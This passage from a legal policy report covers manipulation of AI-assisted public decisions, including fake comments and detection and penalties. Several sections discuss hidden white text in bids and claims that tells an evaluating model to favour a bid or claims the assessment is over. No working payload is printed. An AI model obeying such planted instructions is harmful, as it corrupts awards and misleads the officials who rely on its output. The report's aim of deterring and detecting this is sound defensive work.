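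Benefit claimants need a different kind of disclosure. The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that someone affected by an automated credit assessment must receive an intelligible explanation of how it used her data, and that a formula alone is not enough. Where the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the competing interests. An agency could meet a similar standard by telling a claimant that it refused her application because it recorded an income of €31,000, taken from last year's tax return. This would let her correct an outdated figure without revealing how the agency looks for planted documents.

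## Penalties for manipulation and protection for advocacy

An agency that discovers gaming may want to punish the party responsible as well as correct the decision. Most of the laws it could use are aimed at lies, so they apply well to a false income in an attachment but less well to a hidden instruction to favour a bid, because an instruction is neither true nor false.

### US laws on false statements and claims

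Section 1001 of the US criminal code forbids lying to the federal government and usually carries a maximum of five years in prison. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), prosecutors must prove that someone knowingly and wilfully made a false statement that could have influenced a decision. They needn't prove that it did, so a lie that officials ignored can still be a crime. Courts have also applied the law to false statements made to state and local bodies that spend federal money. The law exempts what parties tell a judge in a court case, where judges can impose their own sanctions.

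Some hidden instructions include a lie, such as a claim that the assessment is already over, but an instruction that only demands a high score does not. Section 1001 also forbids concealing a material fact by a trick, but only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it, and a bidder normally has no specific duty to disclose hidden text. An agency could close much of this gap by asking every bidder to certify that its files contain no hidden text meant for software. A bidder that knowingly signed a false certificate would have made a false statement, whatever the hidden text said.

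The False Claims Act makes anyone who knowingly submits a "false or fraudulent" claim for payment liable for three times the government's losses, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard (Covington, 2026). Courts can treat invoices under a contract won by fraud as false claims, even though the bid itself is not a request for payment. In *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943), the Supreme Court applied the Act to contractors who had rigged their bids, many of whom had certified that the bids were not collusive. The same reasoning might cover a firm that won a contract through a hidden command, and a false certificate would strengthen the case. The Act is less useful for cash benefits because its definition of a claim excludes unrestricted income subsidies (PolicyRisk, *Title 31, §3729*).

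The law in the Social Security Administration's *Civil Monetary Penalties and Assessments for Titles II, VIII, and XVI* allows penalties of up to $5,000 for each false or misleading statement, before adjustment for inflation. It also covers leaving out an important fact when the person knows or should know that the omission is misleading. Under a companion provision, *Administrative Procedure for Imposing Penalties for False or Misleading Statements*, the agency can stop someone's benefits for a time. Both provisions concern facts that affect a benefit, so they probably don't cover a bare command to an AI system.

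The federal crime that best fits a hidden command is conspiracy to defraud the United States. In *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924), the Supreme Court defined this to include obstructing a lawful government function "by deceit, craft, or trickery". The government need not lose money, according to the Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 371—Conspiracy to Defraud the United States*, an archived guide for prosecutors. Hiding text from officials to skew their evaluation looks like trickery even if the text makes no factual claim. However, a conspiracy needs at least two people, so the law could apply to a bidder and a consultant who planned the text together but not to a bidder who acted alone.

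US agencies can also bar a firm from federal contracts, usually for up to three years, if its conduct casts serious doubt on its integrity. They don't need a conviction, so this may be the most practical response to a hidden instruction in a bid.

### Exclusion under EU procurement law

Article 57(4)(i) of the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) provides a ground for exclusion that fits more closely. It lets a contracting authority exclude a bidder that has "undertaken to unduly influence the decision-making process". It does not require a false statement, and the word "undertaken" suggests that an attempt is enough. A hidden instruction should therefore qualify even if the model ignored it. A bidder might argue that it influenced only the authority's software, but that argument is weak when evaluators rely on the software's output.

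The same article covers bidders that negligently provide misleading information that could materially affect the award. Exclusion is optional unless national law requires it and can last at most three years from the event. A bidder can avoid exclusion by showing that it is reliable again, which involves paying for any damage, cooperating with investigators and changing its staff or procedures.

The directive does not define "unduly" in this article, and every bidder tries to influence a decision. An authority that wants to rely on the article should therefore state in its tender documents that it forbids hidden text. The wording may change, because the European Commission proposed in September 2026 to replace the procurement directives with a single regulation, according to Jones Day.

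### Comments under other people's names

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, issued Recommendation 2021-1 on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It asks agencies to welcome identical letters as a single comment with many signatures, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. It also discusses tools for screening out bots and removing duplicates, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021). The recommendation is guidance for agencies and sets no penalties. It covers who sent a comment and how many copies arrived, so it offers little help with a hidden instruction in a comment signed by its real author.

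Whether a false name on a comment breaks federal law is disputed. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), which grew out of a study for ACUS, concluded that nobody had found such comments to violate it. According to the study, false names are probably not material, since agencies do not decide by popularity. Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, writing in ProMarket (2021), replied that political appointees and members of Congress do care how popular a proposal is. Feld's group had opposed the net neutrality repeal, but the legal test supports his argument, because a statement only has to be capable of influencing the decision to be material. The study's position is stronger for a purely technical rule.

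State authorities have obtained penalties anyway. In 2023, three more firms involved in fake comments agreed to pay a total of $615,000 to New York, Colorado and the San Diego District Attorney, according to figures in Insurance Journal (2023). One of them, Lead ID, had fabricated more than half a million responses in other campaigns. It and its owner paid $30,000, or less than six cents per response.

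The broadband companies that funded the 2017 campaign fared better. Arbel reported that New York's investigators had no evidence that the companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", so they concluded that the companies had not broken state law. The investigators criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs. A law that covers reckless disregard, as the False Claims Act does, would make it harder for sponsors to avoid liability by not asking questions.

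### Why most persuasion is lawful

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and the Administrative Procedure Act entitles interested persons to submit "written data, views, or arguments" on a proposed rule, as the Center for Progressive Reform points out. Views and arguments have legal protection even when they are one-sided, emotional or badly reasoned.

Deception has less protection, but how much less depends on the setting. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had campaigned for laws against their trucking rivals, partly through groups that falsely appeared independent. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate antitrust law. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the Court said that misrepresentations tolerated in politics are not immune when used in adjudication. Both cases concerned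 antitrust law, but they suggest that courts would be more willing to punish deception in a bid or benefit claim than in a campaign over a rule.

Tailoring, emotional appeals and AI drafting usually break no law. A bidder that borrows the solicitation's headings has not lied, and neither has a claimant who describes her fear at work. An official can see what they wrote and give it as much weight as it deserves. AI drafting does not change this, because whoever submits a text is responsible for it.

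In a ruling of 20 October 2025, summarised in Bird & Bird's *AI in tenders*, Italy's Council of State rejected a challenge to a winning bidder that had declared using ChatGPT to prepare parts of its bid. The company that came third argued that the bid was unreliable because the AI had described performance the winner could not guarantee. The evaluators had considered many aspects of the bid, and on at least one important criterion they had given a higher score to a bidder that did not plan to use AI. A challenger needs specific, verifiable evidence that the promised performance is infeasible, not just a general objection to AI. The case did not concern an attempt to manipulate an AI reader.

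Similarly, the UK Government's *PPN 017* (2025), a policy note for central government buyers, allows bidders to use AI and compares this to hiring a bid writer. Buyers may use the note's model questions to ask bidders whether they used AI and checked the result, but should not score the answers. If an answer raises doubts, a buyer can ask for clarification, visit the site or request a presentation. In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, Sanchez-Graells observes that an earlier version of the policy focused mainly on hallucinations, false statements that AI makes up.

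Asking bidders whether they used AI would do little to reveal manipulation, because a bidder could write its proposal without AI, add a hidden instruction and truthfully answer "no". Asking about hidden text would be more useful and would not penalise small firms that need help with writing.

### Four possible tests

The table applies four possible tests for manipulation to the cases that agencies are likely to meet.

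| | Hidden from human readers? | False? | Meant to bypass judgement? | Could it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White text telling a model to favour a bid | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flattering but accurate claim | No | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Misleading omission | The missing fact is | Only if it makes another statement untrue | Sometimes | Yes |
| Paid comment campaign whose signers agreed | Sometimes the sponsor is | No | Usually not | Yes |
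| Paid comment campaign with false names | The real author is | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An effect on the outcome does not distinguish manipulation from advocacy, because good advocacy is also supposed to have an effect. Requiring proof of an actual effect would also excuse everyone whose hidden text failed, including the lawyers in the Brazilian labour case. It makes more sense to apply the test under section 1001, which is whether the text could have influenced the decision, and to use that test only to exclude trivial cases such as a leftover watermark.

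A test of falsity is easier to apply, but it misses the white text and many omissions. In March 2025, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Thompson v. United States* that a law against false statements to lenders does not cover statements that are misleading but true (SCOTUSblog, *Thompson v. United States*). The ruling does not settle what Section 1001 covers, because that section has broader wording.

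The False Claims Act covers some half-truths. In its 2016 *Escobar* ruling, the Supreme Court treated a mental health provider's bills as misrepresentations because they listed specific services without disclosing serious breaches of staffing and licensing rules, according to FindLaw. A bidder that merely leaves a failed project out of its three chosen examples is harder to catch.

Agencies can solve much of this problem by asking better questions. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a witness was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account and truthfully answered that his company had. The Supreme Court reversed his perjury conviction and put the burden on the questioner to press for a clear answer. If an agency asks for all recent contracts instead of three examples, a bidder that knowingly leaves one out has given a false answer.

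Intent to bypass judgement comes closest to describing what is wrong with a hidden command, but intent is hard to prove and the standard is easy to apply too broadly. An official could accuse an angry claimant of trying to cloud the issue, or a flattering bidder of exploiting a model's known weakness. If people could be penalised for anger or flattery, some would leave out information the agency needs.

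A rule against hidden text should start with concealment from human readers, because an investigator can establish it from the file and people can tell in advance what is forbidden. The rule should apply only to text that someone deliberately hid and that could influence the assessment, so that it doesn't penalize people who use faulty templates or add image descriptions for blind readers. It would then cover a hidden list of genuine qualifications as well as a hidden command. It should not cover omitted facts, since every advocate leaves some out, or a campaign's undisclosed sponsor, which is a matter for lobbying rules.

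This test would not cover a visible command. *Hammerschmidt* gives some support for treating such a command more leniently, because the Court distinguished deceit from open defiance of the government. An agency can ignore an open request for full marks, and a note directing AI readers to the safety record may be harmless. But a command on page 700 is hidden in practice if nobody reads that far. An agency that wants to penalise such text should ban instructions to software in its filing rules, so that everyone knows beforehand.

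### Proof and fairness

A file can contain hidden text but no evidence of who put it there. Suppose a consultant adds white text to a small firm's bid without the firm's knowledge. The firm has not knowingly deceived anyone, but if ignorance were always a complete defence, firms would have a reason not to check their consultants' work. An agency could penalise the consultant, and hold the firm responsible only if the firm knew, ignored warning signs or skipped a simple check that the tender required. Emails and earlier drafts would help establish which of these happened. The EU's rules already let such a firm regain eligibility to bid if it cooperates and improves its procedures.

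Claimants without lawyers need more protection. Someone who copies a template from the internet may not know what it contains, and a "should know" standard could be harsh on her. Social Security law partly recognises this difference by setting a higher maximum penalty for paid representatives. Hidden text doesn't change whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit, so the agency can remove the text, decide the claim on the remaining evidence and reserve penalties for deliberate or repeated attempts. Likewise, the Connecticut judge ordered the man to file on paper but did not stop him from arguing his case.

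Penalties also deter poorly when agencies rarely detect manipulation. To make hidden text unprofitable, the loss from being caught must exceed the expected gain divided by the chance of detection. Suppose hidden text raises a bidder's chance of winning a contract worth $1 million in profit by 5 percentage points, for an expected gain of $50,000. The loss would have to exceed $2.5 million if the chance of detection is 2%, but only $100,000 if it is 50%.

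A three-year exclusion might cost a large contractor $2.5 million, but a fine of that size would bankrupt many small firms, and most claimants could never pay it. Very large penalties also make wrongful accusations more harmful. Scanning every file for hidden text would let an agency use smaller penalties, provided a person investigates each flagged file before the agency punishes anyone. Scanning would not catch misleading omissions or false names on comments, which agencies can find only by checking records or contacting the people named.
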